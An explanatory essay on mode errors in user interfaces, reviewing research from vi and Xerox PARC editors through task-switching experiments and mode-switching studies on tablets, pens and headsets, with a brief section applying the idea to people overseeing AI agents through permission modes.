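# Mode errors, mode-switching input devices, and what they predict for the oversight of AI agents

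## What a mode is and what counts as a mode error

A person makes a mode error when a control does different things at different times and they use it expecting the wrong one. The classic examples come from text editors, and the plainest is from vi, a Unix editor from the 1970s. A programmer types a missing word into a line, then presses the l key four times to move the cursor to the right. The key does that only after she has pressed Escape to end text entry, which she hasn't done, so "llll" appears in the line instead.

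The trouble is that vi has two modes. In command mode, letters are commands. In insert mode, letters are text. A few keys are enough to show the pattern:

| Key | Effect in command mode | Effect in insert mode |
|---|---|---|
| h | moves the cursor left | types "h" |
| l | moves the cursor right | types "l" |
| i | switches to insert mode | types "i" |
| Escape | none, apart from a beep | switches to command mode |

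A mode is one column of such a table, a state of a system in which a given input has an effect that it does not have in another state. Let E(m, x) be the effect of input x in mode m. In vi, E(command, l) is a movement of the cursor and E(insert, l) is a letter on the screen. A user who believes the mode is b when it is really m chooses x to get E(b, x) but gets E(m, x). The action is a mode error if E(m, x) is not what the user wanted.

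A false belief about the mode leads to a mode error only if the user's action has a different effect in the actual mode. Someone who has lost track of vi's mode and presses Escape, for example, ends up in command mode either way. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) asked people to insert "errorerror" at marked places in a document, using a cut-down version of vi. They counted two kinds of mode error: cursor commands entered as text, and pieces of "errorerror" entered as commands. Experienced vi users often pressed Escape when already in command mode. Some of those presses may have been real errors, but most looked like a habit of making sure, so the researchers ran their statistics with and without them. Where people switched modes with a foot pedal, the researchers also excluded wrong keystrokes within 200 milliseconds of the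 pedal's response, reasoning that the typist had the right mode in mind but had mistimed the pedal. Counting mode errors therefore requires judging what the user believed, and a keystroke log is only indirect evidence of that.

### Slips and mistakes

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman placed mode errors within a general theory of human error. He examined roughly 1,000 slips, which he defined as actions that the person did not intend, and looked for the point at which each had gone wrong. About 200 of the slips came from his own collection.

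In Norman's theory, an intention activates a set of schemas, organised units of memory that each control part of a skilled action. A schema then fires when the situation fits its conditions well enough. This lets people drive home with little attention to each turn, but it also explains why a driver who meant to stop at the fish shop can forget to do so. An error can occur when the person forms the intention, when the schemas become active, or when they fire. Norman placed mode errors in the forming of the intention, because the person has misclassified the situation. The later steps go as they should, so the programmer in vi picks the correct command for command mode and types it accurately.

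His 1983 follow-up, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, describes a slip as an error in which the user's intention was right but the result did not match it. In a mistake, the intention itself is wrong, often because the person misunderstands how the system works. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) adds that people detect a mistake only later, from its consequences, because they chose the action deliberately, whereas they notice many slips while making them.

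Mode errors fit this scheme a little awkwardly because they are slips that begin with a false belief, as many mistakes do. They count as slips because the belief concerns only the present state of the system. The programmer knows how vi works and what she wants from it, but she is wrong about which column of the table applies.

The damage from a mode error depends on what the input does in the mode the user didn't intend. Norman reports an experimental editor in which a person who typed "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the loss. Bravo, an editor from Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), allowed much the same accident because "e" selected everything and "d" deleted it. Digital Seams' *The Gypsy document editor* calls these "Everything Delete" mishaps.

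Norman's category is wider than the table definition. He includes a man who reached up to take off glasses he was not wearing, and another who picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it. Each did something suited to a different situation, but neither was using a device whose controls had changed their meaning, and Norman thought habit might also explain both cases. Research on teams of people and machines broadens the term in a different way. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) defines mode error as a difference between the actual and the intended mode of operation, whether it arises from miscommunication or because a person selects an incorrect mode. This would include an operator who deliberately chooses a mode out of bad judgement, which Norman would class as a mistake instead of a mode error. The narrow definition is more useful for asking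 about causes, because a clearer display of the current mode might help the programmer in vi but would not help that operator.

### The campaign against modes

One way to prevent mode errors is to eliminate modes, which the computer scientist Larry Tesler spent much of his career at Xerox PARC and Apple trying to do. In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, Tesler (2012) repeats his published 1981 definition of a mode as a state of the interface that lasts for some time, belongs to no particular object, and does nothing except "place an interpretation on operator input".

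Tesler traced many modes to the grammar of commands. In NLS, an editor from Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, a user deleted a word by typing D for delete and W for word, clicking on the word, and confirming. Because the verb came first, typing D put the system in a mode in which it waited for an object. Tesler had the user select the word first and then give the command, which could run at once without a waiting state. Gypsy, the editor that he and Tim Mott finished at PARC in 1975, worked this way. Typing always put text at the insertion point. Moving text took two separate commands, cut and paste, and between them the user could search, type or do almost anything else.

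There is some evidence that removing modes helped. Tesler cites a 1981 study in which Terry Roberts and Tom Moran compared experienced users of several editors. Gypsy's users finished a set of benchmark tasks in two-thirds of the time that NLS's users took. But the study compared whole editors, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from removing modes. Gypsy also needed fewer keystrokes and could do fewer things than the other editors.

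Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, included the user's attention in his definition of a mode. In the version quoted on *Modes*, a DePaul University course page, an interface is modal with respect to a given gesture when its current state is not the user's locus of attention and it will give one of several responses to the gesture, depending on that state. The same program can therefore be modal at one moment and not at the next. A person who has just pressed "i" in vi, and is thinking about having done so, does not face a modal interface in Raskin's sense. If the telephone rings and draws her attention away, the interface becomes modal for her.

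The definition rests on a strong psychological claim, which Raskin makes in *User Interface Designers, Slaves of Fashion*, that people cannot pay attention to their task and to the state of the system at the same time. He finds mode errors even in software that its makers considered modeless. For example, a user selects a phrase, sees that the selection is too long, and drags the mouse across part of it to select again. Because the text is already selected, dragging moves it instead. Raskin also objects to cut-and-paste, because the cut text goes to an invisible store where the user can forget it and then lose it by cutting something else. Tesler had already answered that objection. He accepted that this happens, but thought the freedom to do other things between cutting and pasting was worth the risk, provided the user could undo the loss.

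According to Brown University's *Jef Raskin The Humane Interface*, a set of notes on his book, Raskin thought indicators of the current mode can help but fall far short of solving the problem. He preferred what he called quasimodes, which last only while the user physically maintains them, as when holding down the Shift key. The pressure of the finger is a constant reminder of the mode. Quasimodes take physical effort and can require awkward hand positions on the keyboard, so they suit brief commands better than continuous typing.

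Sellen and colleagues doubted that anyone could abolish modes. The Macintosh of their day had a reputation for being modeless, but they found many modes in it. The user enters one when a dialog box opens or when the cursor changes from an arrow to a text marker. In the Finder, the Macintosh's file manager, typing usually does little when nothing is selected, but it may rename a selected file, and they describe this as a common mode error. In their view, a so-called modeless interface often has modes but gives enough context to prevent errors and makes the modes easy to enter and leave. They also expected the pressure to use modes to grow, because programs keep gaining functions while the number of basic actions available to a user stays about the same.

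This dispute is partly about words. A selected file is not a mode under Tesler's definition, because the selection is a state that belongs to an object. It is a mode under Raskin's definition only when the user is not attending to it, and it is a mode under the table definition because the same keys have different effects. The user who renames a file by accident has the same problem under all three definitions. Tesler came close to his critics on the practical question. He accepted that modes can be good in graphics programs, where choosing a tool resembles picking up a brush, as long as feedback about the current mode appears where the user is almost certain to be looking. The table definition is the most convenient for comparing very different systems, because anyone can apply it by trying an input in each state. It does not cover what the user knows, which researchers treat separately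 as mode awareness. A user with mode awareness knows which mode a system is in, what it will do there and what it may switch to next.

### Held and latched modes

A held mode lasts only while the user keeps up an action, such as holding down Shift to type capital letters. A latched mode stays on after one action until another action ends it, as when one press of Caps Lock turns capitals on and a second press turns them off. Raskin's "quasimode" and the "user-maintained" mode of Sellen and colleagues are both held modes, while "system-maintained" and "persistent" modes are latched. The distinction is about how a mode persists, not what it does. For example, StickyKeys, an accessibility setting for people who cannot press two keys at once, keeps Shift active after the user releases it.

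With a latched mode, the user has to remember an action that may have happened minutes ago or look for a sign of it, whereas a held mode doesn't require that memory. In Sellen and colleagues' experiments, expert vi users made fewer mode errors with a pedal they had to keep pressed than with one that latched. Held modes are not always safer, though. In *Eyes on Many* (Bashar, Pfeuffer and colleagues, 2026), 30 people wearing a headset selected groups of objects, using hand gestures or voice commands to turn multiple selection on and off. They entered the mode faster with the held gestures, but a latched gesture, the double pinch, gave the best completion times and error rates. The worst of the four techniques was a held half-pinch, in which thumb and forefinger hover a few centimetres apart. If the fingers drifted too far apart, the system returned to single selection without the user intending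 it. Holding a mode helps only if the person can tell that the hold is still working, which is harder with a pose in mid-air than with a pedal or Shift key that gives the body something firm to press against.

### From text editors to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or using a browser. Agents usually need human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when necessary to reduce a risk. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop or change a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which follows a system's behaviour over many tasks and may lead to retraining. A person supervising an agent at work is doing real-time oversight, and can do it through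 coarse monitoring (following plans, summaries and outcomes without deciding on each action) or fine-grained intervention (deciding on, correcting or taking over single actions). Many agents also have permission modes, settings that determine which actions run immediately, which need approval and which are blocked. When an action needs approval, the interface shows a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse it.

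A permission mode fits the table definition well. When an overseer types "delete the old test files", the agent proposes each deletion and waits in one mode, but deletes the files without asking in another. An overseer who has forgotten that the agent no longer asks, and types the instruction expecting to see the list first, has made a mode error in the same sense as the programmer in vi. An overseer who reads the list and wrongly judges the files worthless has instead made a mistake.

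The term "mode" fits coarse monitoring and fine-grained intervention less well, because these are things a person does, not states of the agent. An overseer can turn from a summary to a single command and back while every control keeps its meaning, so there is no second set of meanings to confuse with the first. A mode error becomes possible when a change in what the overseer does comes with a change in the agent's setting, or should. For example, someone may step back to watch from a distance but leave the agent in a setting meant for close supervision, or step in to decide on single actions while the agent is still free to act without asking. It is an open question whether people who switch between monitoring and intervention make the errors that users of modal controls make, how often they do, and whether the causes are those psychologists found at the keyboard. Most of the evidence so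 far is indirect.

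## How people lose track of the active mode

The programmer who types "llll" into her document has gone through several steps before the letters appear. She presses "i" to enter insert mode, and her attention moves to the word she wants to add. While she types it, and perhaps answers a colleague's question, her memory of the mode weakens or newer thoughts displace it. Then she wants to move right and presses the l key out of habit. Because vi is still in insert mode, the key adds a letter. Psychologists have mostly studied these steps one at a time, with tasks much simpler than editing a document.

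### Registering a change of mode

People take time to register a new mode, even when an instruction announces it. Altmann and Gray (2000), in *Managing Attention by Preparing to Forget*, measured this delay in an experiment that closely resembles a hidden mode. People saw strings such as "222222" and answered "<" or ">". They had to judge either whether the string had more or fewer than five characters or whether the repeated digit was above or below five. The right answer to "222222" is ">" when counting characters and "<" when judging the digit. An instruction named the task and then vanished, and the next 7 to 13 strings gave no sign of which task applied. A typical session had 3,840 strings and 384 instructions.

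People spent 850 milliseconds on each instruction, about twice as long as on a string, although they only had to read it and press the space bar. They also spent 124 milliseconds longer on the first string after an instruction than on the second. Altmann and Gray added the two figures and estimated that people need 974 milliseconds to commit the task to memory.

Altmann and Gray's theory predicts about the same amount. In it, each memory has an activation, which determines how quickly and reliably a person can retrieve it. Activation equals ln(2n/√T), where n is the number of retrievals so far and T is the memory's age. If someone rehearses an instruction E times while reading it, then retrieves it once for each of R strings, its activation at the end is ln(2(E + R)/√R), with time measured in strings. This falls until R equals E, then rises. Altmann and Gray assumed that people rehearse just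 enough for the memory to keep fading until the next instruction arrives, since a faded instruction interferes less with its successor. With an average of ten strings per instruction, that means ten rehearsals, which take one second at 100 milliseconds each. The prediction depends on their assumption about how much rehearsal is best.

The participants had nothing else to do while the instruction was on the screen. A programmer who presses "i" while already thinking about the missing word may attend to the mode change for much less than a second, in which case she would form only a weak memory of it.

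### Carry-over from the previous mode

People do worse just after switching tasks, even when they know which task applies. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed people a letter and a digit together, such as "A7". The pair moved clockwise around the four quarters of the screen. In the upper quarters people classified the digit as odd or even, and in the lower quarters they classified the letter as a vowel or a consonant, using the same two keys. The task therefore changed on every second trial, and the pair's position always showed which task was due.

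People were slower and less accurate on trials where the task changed. This difference, called the switch cost, shrank as the pause before the next pair grew to 0.6 seconds, so people could do some of the preparation in advance. But even with a pause of 1.2 seconds, people were still much slower on the first trial of the new task, and only on that trial. Longer pauses reduced the switch cost only when the pause stayed the same throughout a block of trials. They did not help when the pause varied at random, which is hard to explain if the old task simply fades with time.

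Later experiments measured the size of these effects. *Putting a stereotype to the test* (2019) looked for sex differences in multitasking and found none in switch costs. Participants took 889 milliseconds on switch trials and 808 on repetitions, with error rates of 4.0% and 3.4%. In *Shifting attention between visual dimensions as a source of switch costs* (Elchlepp, Best and colleagues, 2017), 21 students classified coloured letters by letter or by colour. Increasing the warning time from 0.2 seconds to one second cut the switch cost by about 55% in the colour task but only 30% in the letter task.

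Psychologists disagree about why switching tasks still slows people who have had time to prepare. Rogers and Monsell proposed that part of the mental adjustment cannot begin until people see something to respond to. In *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010) review another proposal, that people prepare completely on some trials and not at all on others. When experimenters paid people to be fast, however, the share of fully prepared trials rose only marginally. Elchlepp and colleagues found that perception contributes to the delay. A brain response to colour came about 17 milliseconds later when people had just switched to the colour task, even after a full second's warning.

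What the person last did also seems to matter more than what they last read. Yamaguchi and Swainson (*Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?*, 2025) suggest that processing an instruction and carrying out the task contribute separately to the switch cost, and that carrying out the task may have the more persistent effect. They cite an earlier experiment in which longer preparation reduced the cost from 75 to 25 milliseconds when people had only seen the previous instruction, but from 78 to 53 when they had acted on it. Nobody tested statistically whether the two reductions differed.

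Delays this short matter little to someone editing a document. Rogers and Monsell's participants also hadn't lost track of the task, since they could tell what to do from its location on the screen. But their experiment does explain why knowing the mode doesn't fully protect against errors. The settings for the previous task can still influence the next response.

### Forgetting and interruption

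When nothing on the screen shows the current task, people get worse at it the longer they go without a reminder. In Altmann and Gray's experiment, people became slightly slower and slightly more error-prone from the second string after an instruction onwards, until the next instruction restored their performance. Their later *Forgetting to Remember* reports the same gradual decline and attributes it to fading memory of the current task. However, Kiesel and colleagues point out that Rogers and Monsell did not find this decline in predictable runs of four trials, though another group found it in runs of three. One possible reason is that Rogers and Monsell's display made it unnecessary to remember the task, but Kiesel and colleagues treat the question as unsettled.

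Interruptions make it even harder to keep track of the mode. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that goals compete in memory as other memories do, and that the most active one directs behaviour. When a person turns to something else, the new goal becomes more active, and the old one can direct behaviour again only with help from a cue. The cue works only if the person noticed it together with the goal before turning away and notices it again on returning. For the programmer in vi, a half-typed word might be a reminder that she was inserting text. A finished word would be a poorer cue, because it looks the same whether or not she has pressed Escape.

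Altmann and Trafton tested the theory with a computer simulation of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver must set aside the goal of moving a large disk until the smaller ones are out of the way. In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving a similar puzzle. The participants took longer to retrieve their goal after longer interruptions and after more complex ones, so elapsed time is only part of the explanation.

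An interruption of even a few seconds can make people lose track of where they are in a task. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) trained 300 students to repeat a sequence of seven steps whose initials spell UNRAVEL. At U, for example, the students reported whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R whether one was red or yellow. Every display allowed any of the seven steps, so they had to remember which came next. About every six steps, a short code replaced the display, and they had to type it before continuing.

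| Interruption | Average length | Wrong step just after it | Wrong step at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing four characters | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Typing two letters | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

People who chose the right step carried it out as accurately as before, so the interruptions affected their memory of where they were but not their skill. The shorter interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step, so the passage of time alone cannot explain the extra errors. Altmann and colleagues think that turning to the code breaks the chain of associations that normally leads from one step to the next. After the longer interruption, people repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one, whereas skipping was more common during uninterrupted work.

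Losing one's place in a sequence is not a mode error, because each response in UNRAVEL meant the same thing throughout. But both begin when a person acts on a false belief about the current state. For instance, someone who forgets having pressed Escape may go on typing text as if still in insert mode. The interruptions in these studies lasted seconds, so the studies do not show how quickly people lose track over the minutes or hours that someone might leave an automated system running.

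### Habit and expertise

Habit can override a person's memory of the active mode. In habit capture, a familiar situation triggers the usual action even though the present state calls for a different one. Norman gives the example of a driver who forgets to stop at the fish shop. In experiments, Rogers and Monsell found that people responded more slowly, and that switching tasks slowed them more, when the display included a character that belonged to the other task. A digit tended to bring the digit task to mind even when only the letter mattered.

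Monsell, Sumner and Waters (2003) had people switch between judging whether a digit was high or low and judging whether it was odd or even. More time to prepare reduced the loss of performance from switching, but not the interference from the irrelevant task. Altmann and Trafton's theory also predicts that the more a person strengthens a goal now, the more likely it is to take over later, when they should be doing something else.

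Practice therefore strengthens the actions on which mode errors depend, but it does not necessarily make people better at tracking the mode. In the pedal and keyboard experiment by Sellen and colleagues, expert vi users made more mode errors on average than novices, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers suggest that experts can tolerate more errors because they recover from them easily. Novices were more cautious and often deliberately looked for a sign of the mode after an interruption.

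The experts' behaviour could be sensible, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each input has a 5% chance of being a mode error and checking the mode takes 0.2 seconds. An expert who can repair an error in one second loses an average of only 0.05 seconds per input by not checking. A novice who needs ten seconds loses 0.5 seconds, so checking is worthwhile. The calculation changes for the expert too if an error deletes something that nobody can restore, but a habit of not checking that formed when errors were easy to repair may persist.

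Experts also develop protective habits, such as pressing Escape an extra time, which works only because Escape always leads to the same mode. Sellen and colleagues gave experts a pedal that switched modes with each press. An extra press would have put them in the wrong mode, so they had no equivalent way to make sure they were in the right one.

### An illustrative model of mode errors

A simple model, which is an illustration and not a fit to any of these experiments, puts the steps together:

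expected mode errors = N × w × u × d

Here N is the number of inputs, w is the chance that the user is wrong about the mode, u is the chance that the user acts without checking, and d is the chance that the input has a different effect in the believed and actual modes. In the model, a check always reveals the mode. With 200 inputs, w = 0.05, u = 0.8 and d = 0.5, the user is on average wrong about the mode at 10 inputs, acts without checking at 8 of those, and makes 4 mode errors.

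Altmann and Gray's strings show why d belongs in the model. Someone who judges the digit in "222222" when they should be counting characters gives the wrong answer. With "777777", the answer is ">" in both tasks, so the same confusion causes no error and doesn't show up in the results.

The known remedies act on different terms:

| Remedy | Main effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Showing the mode where the user is already looking | lowers w |
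| Making the user hold a control to keep the mode on | lowers w |
| Leaving a cue that the user notices before and after an interruption | lowers w |
| Playing a different sound with each keystroke in each mode | lowers w for later inputs, since the first wrong key has already had its effect |
| Pressing Escape to make sure | lowers u, if this counts as a check |
| Giving an input the same effect in both modes | lowers d |
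| Removing the modes altogether | reduces d to zero |
| Providing an undo command | changes none of the terms, but makes each error cheaper |

Sellen and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Monk in which such sounds cut mode errors by a third. A command that replaces several keystrokes would lower N, since the programmer could move four places with one input instead of four.

The terms are unlikely to be independent, so measuring each one across all inputs can give the wrong answer. The multiplication is exact only if u is the chance that the user acts without checking when her belief is wrong, and d is the chance that the input has a different effect in those same unchecked cases. Suppose she checks before one input in five, but only when she feels unsure. If her wrong beliefs feel as certain as her correct ones, she never checks when it would help, so u is 1 rather than 0.8 and she makes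 5 errors instead of 4. If being wrong usually comes with doubt, as it may for a novice returning from an interruption, u is lower than 0.8 and she makes fewer than 4.

A remedy can also change more than one term. A good indicator might halve w to 0.025 and bring the expected errors down to 2. But if the user starts relying on a general sense that she knows the mode and stops checking altogether, the expected errors would be 2.5. Frequent requests to check could also lose some of their effect as the user pays less attention to them.

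Errors also come in runs, because one wrong belief can affect several inputs. The four letters in "llll" are four wrong inputs but only one lapse of memory. An expected total of 4 could therefore mean four separate lapses or one that lasted four keystrokes. A run's length depends on when the user notices the mistake. In vi the unwanted letters appear at once beside the cursor, but a user who can't see a command's effects has no such reason to stop.

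## The time and errors that a mode switch costs

Researchers measure the time a mode switch adds by timing a stretch of work that includes switches, timing the same work without them, and taking the difference. Timing only the switch itself, such as the fraction of a second it takes to press Escape in vi, would miss any effect it has on the typing around it. Dillon, Edey and Tombaugh introduced this subtraction method in 1990 to measure the time added by choosing commands. *Experimental Analysis of Mode Switching Techniques in Pen-based User Interfaces* (Li, Hinckley and colleagues, 2005) applied it to pens, and later researchers adapted its design for touchscreens and headsets.

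### The subtraction method

*Experimental Analysis of Mode Switching Techniques in Touch-based User Interfaces* (Surale, Matulic and Vogel, 2017) used the method to compare six ways of switching modes on a tablet. Participants saw a row of five rectangles and drew a line through each with a finger. In the baseline task, all five were grey and needed only an ordinary touch. In the compound task, the second and fourth were red, and participants had to cross those in a second mode, which changed only the colour of the line. One way to switch to it was to hold the finger still for half a second before drawing.

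The first rectangle made sure that everyone started in the ordinary mode. The second and third rectangles then formed one cycle, and the fourth and fifth formed another. In the compound task, a participant entered the second mode, crossed a red rectangle, left the mode and crossed a grey one. These are the average times in milliseconds for the baseline and for the long press:

| Task | Move to first rectangle | Cross it | Move to next rectangle | Cross it | Whole cycle |
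|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 323 | 196 | 317 | 195 | 1,031 |
| Long press | 392 | 1,239 | 415 | 220 | 2,266 |

The long press therefore added 2,266 − 1,031 = 1,235 milliseconds, which covers entering and leaving the mode. Surale and colleagues report 1,244 milliseconds because they subtracted block by block. Each participant alternated between five baseline blocks and four compound blocks, and the researchers compared each compound block with the baseline blocks on either side of it, which reduces the influence of practice and tiredness.

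The half-second hold accounts for 500 of the 1,235 milliseconds, and the remaining 735 is still more than the total for any other technique. Some of the remainder may come from false starts, since the half second began again if the finger strayed outside a circle with a 3-millimetre radius. Participants also took 98 milliseconds longer than in the baseline to reach the next rectangle, even though lifting the finger had already ended the mode. All six techniques had a delay of up to 197 milliseconds at this point. Part of this delay may be the switch cost that Rogers and Monsell measured. But participants also had to notice that the next rectangle was grey, whereas in the baseline they had no colours to tell apart, and subtracting the baseline time cannot separate the two effects.

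The method assumes that people make the same movements in both tasks. Surale and colleagues checked this for four of the techniques and found that the finger travelled 55.2 millimetres per cycle, against 53.8 in the baseline. Short switching times are still hard to measure, because each is a difference between two noisy averages. For the fastest technique, 33 of about 288 measurements were slightly negative. The researchers also used only cycles without errors, so the switching times leave out any time spent noticing and repairing a mode error.

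### Touchscreens and pens

Half of the 36 participants sat with the tablet on a desk, and the other half stood and held it on the forearm. Their posture had no significant effect on switching time, but the technique had a large one:

| How the participant entered the second mode | Average cost of a switch (ms) |
|---|---|
| Touching with two fingers | 222 |
| Holding an on-screen button with the other hand | 311 |
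| Pressing the thumb against the index finger | 408 |
| Touching with a knuckle | 500 |
| Pressing hard | 568 |
| Holding the finger still (long press) | 1,244 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the knuckle and the hard press. Someone who switched modes 500 times a day would spend just under two minutes switching with two fingers and a little over ten minutes with a long press.

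Surale and colleagues divided mode errors into mode-in errors, where a person fails to enter a mode when it is needed, and mode-out errors, where the person fails to leave it afterwards. Crossing a red rectangle with an ordinary touch, for example, was a mode-in error. Mode-in error rates ran from 1.0% to 5.0% among seated participants and from 0.7% to 6.9% among those standing. Mode-out rates were lower, from 0.3% with two fingers to 3.1% with the hard press, which makes sense because every technique was a held mode that ended when the participant let go.

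Some of these errors may have come from the equipment. Tablets could not measure pressure reliably, so the researchers detected a hard press with an armband that sensed muscle tension. In a pilot test with five people, the armband classified presses correctly almost 99% of the time. An armband error rate of about 1% would be a substantial part of a 3.1% mode-out rate.

In the pen experiments, the speed and accuracy of a mode switch depended heavily on the details of the technique. Li and colleagues compared pressing a button on the pen's barrel, holding the pen still, pressing a button with the other hand, pressing harder with the pen, and turning it over to use the eraser end. The other-hand button was fastest, and holding the pen still was significantly slower and more prone to error than the rest. Switching took 139 milliseconds with the other-hand button and 284 with harder pressure,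 both about half of what Surale and colleagues later measured with fingers. However, a second pen study, by Tu and colleagues, measured 304 milliseconds for the button and 228 for pressure, which reverses the order. Holding the pen still caused the most errors in the first study, where the screen was slippery, and the fewest in the second.

Surale and colleagues suggest that the button did so well in the first pen study partly because it was physical, so participants could rest a finger on it between switches. On the tablet, participants had to hover a finger over an on-screen button, because touching it would have changed the mode. Buttons for the other hand can therefore have quite different switching times and error rates, and a designer can't assume that a figure from one device applies to another.

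### More than two modes

All of these experiments had two modes, but many programs have more. Ruiz, Bunt and Lank (2008), in *A model of non-preferred hand mode switching*, modelled what happens to switching time as a designer adds modes that the user selects with the other hand. They used the Hick-Hyman law, a standard result about how long people take to choose among alternatives. For n equally likely choices, a common form of the law is:

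T = a + b log₂ n

Here T is the time to respond, a is the part that does not depend on the number of choices, and b is the time added by each doubling of that number. Ruiz and colleagues concluded that the time added by extra modes grows with the logarithm of their number, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with their experimental data.

Suppose b is 150 milliseconds, a figure invented for illustration. Going from two modes to four adds 150 milliseconds, and so does going from four to eight. Going from seven modes to eight adds only 150 × log₂(8/7), or about 29 milliseconds. An interface can therefore gain modes without becoming much slower to use. But the model only predicts time and assumes that the user knows which mode to choose, so it isn't evidence that people can keep track of eight modes almost as well as seven.

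Mode switches may also take less time if people can make them while doing something else. *Concurrent bimanual stylus interaction* (Lank, Ruiz and Cowan, 2006) studied people who changed modes with one hand while drawing with the other. According to the summary in *Experimental Analysis of Single Mode Switching Techniques in Augmented Reality* (Smith, Wang and colleagues, 2019), gestures with a switch did not take significantly longer than gestures without one when the switch and the gesture could overlap. This requires the system to accept a mode change after the gesture has begun. Surale and colleagues think that accepting late changes would also reduce mode-in errors on touchscreens. They would allow a long delay where a late change does little harm, such as changing the style of a line, and a short one where it would be disruptive, such as switching from drawing to moving the page.

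### Headsets

Mode errors become more common when only a mid-air hand gesture indicates the mode. In *Experimental Analysis of Bare Hand Mid-air Mode-Switching Techniques in Virtual Reality*, Surale, Matulic and Vogel (2019) asked 16 people to draw lines between pairs of spheres. Participants used an ordinary pinch for blue spheres and a second mode for red ones, which they entered with one of seven hand actions or a button on a controller in the other hand. The button was fastest, at 331 milliseconds. Pointing with the index finger of the drawing hand was slowest, at 955 milliseconds, and had the highest mode-in error rate, 7.6%. Raising the palm of the other hand had the lowest, 0.6%.

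The researchers had chosen a fist, an open palm and a pointing finger for the drawing hand because they expected postures that look so different from a pinch to prevent confusion. All three were slow and error-prone, and one participant said that pointing, the fist and the pinch felt the same. In a second experiment, 12 people switched modes by pinching with the middle finger instead of the index finger. This added only 233 milliseconds, about the same as a controller button. Changing between very different postures takes time, and the difference may help the camera tell them apart more than it helps the person.

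Smith and colleagues found a clear trade-off between speed and accuracy in an augmented-reality headset, which adds virtual objects to the user's view of the room. A coloured panel showed 19 people which mode a virtual ball should be in before they moved it. Reaching deeper into the ball was the quickest way to change the mode, at 2.35 seconds, but it led to mode errors in 14.37% of trials that needed a switch. Using a button on the headset took 3.09 seconds and caused no errors. These times include reading the panel and reaching for the ball, so they are not comparable with results obtained by subtraction.

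Reaching saves 0.74 seconds but causes 0.1437 errors per switch. The two techniques therefore take the same total time if an error takes about 5.1 seconds (0.74 ÷ 0.1437) to repair. If repairs take longer than that, the slower button saves time overall, and a designer who compared only the switching times would choose the wrong technique.

The highest error rates come from *Align-to-Scale* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents techniques for resizing virtual objects with one hand. On current headsets, a user typically moves an object by looking at it and pinching, but needs both hands to resize it. In the new techniques, the mode depends on the hand's position. A pinch moves the object unless the hand is on the line between the eyes and the object, in which case the hand resizes it. Two of the techniques entered resizing mode when the angle between the gaze and the hand fell below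 15 degrees and left it when the angle rose above 17 degrees, a gap meant to prevent accidental exits.

Twenty people moved a sphere to a target and then resized it to match. A trial counted as an error if the system entered the wrong mode at either stage:

| Technique | Trials with a mode-switching error |
|---|---|
| Two-handed resizing | 20.5% |
| One hand, with the space between the fingers overlapping the object | 24.2% |
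| One hand, pinching in line with the gaze, then pushing or pulling | 34.2% |
| One hand, using the angle between gaze and hand, resizing by finger spread | 39.8% |
| One hand, using the same angle, resizing by the angle between the fingertips as seen from the eyes | 42.7% |

These error rates include cases in which the system mistook one gesture for another, and each trial offered two chances to go wrong, so the rates don't measure how often people confused the modes. A participant who pinched correctly to move the sphere, but whose hand happened to be near the line of sight, could set off resizing without having been mistaken about the mode beforehand. The results are better evidence of how hard it is for a system to infer the intended mode from eyes and hands than of how well people remember the mode.

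Leaving the mode also caused problems. With the techniques that relied on alignment alone, the object kept changing size while participants moved their hand out of line, which altered the size they had just set. With the push-or-pull technique, they could stop resizing at once by releasing the pinch. Participants preferred it to the other one-handed techniques, although the overlap technique had fewer mode-switching errors.

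### When the task shows which mode to use

In these studies, it was obvious which mode each trial needed. Surale and colleagues marked the modes with red and grey rectangles on the tablet, and red and blue spheres in the headset. In *Exploring Head-based Mode-Switching in Virtual Reality*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested switching modes with head movements and displayed text above the spheres showing which movement to use. On the tablet, the colour of the line and a small circle in the corner also showed which mode was active. The modes alternated in a fixed order every second or so, and a beep followed every mistake.

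Participants had almost nothing to remember under these conditions. Many of their mode-in errors were probably failures of execution, such as a press that was too light or a fist that the camera did not recognise. In the model from the previous section, a failed switch raises w, the chance of being wrong about the mode, because the person thinks the switch has worked. Forgetting a switch made several minutes ago also raises w, but none of these experiments gave people time to forget. Seeing the wrong colour also corrected a false belief about the mode almost immediately, so one lapse could rarely lead to a run of errors like "llll".

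A one-second delay hardly matters to an overseer who changes an AI agent's permission mode every ten minutes. Her chance of pressing the wrong key also does little to predict her chance of later forgetting what she pressed.

### Robot arms

Some people with limited use of their arms use a joystick to control a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair, and they have to decide for themselves which mode they need. Moving and turning the robot's hand in every direction takes six independent controls, and opening and closing it takes a seventh. A joystick that tilts forwards and sideways and also twists provides only three, so the arm needs at least three modes. On arms made by Kinova, the same tilt of the stick may move the hand, turn the wrist or move the fingers.

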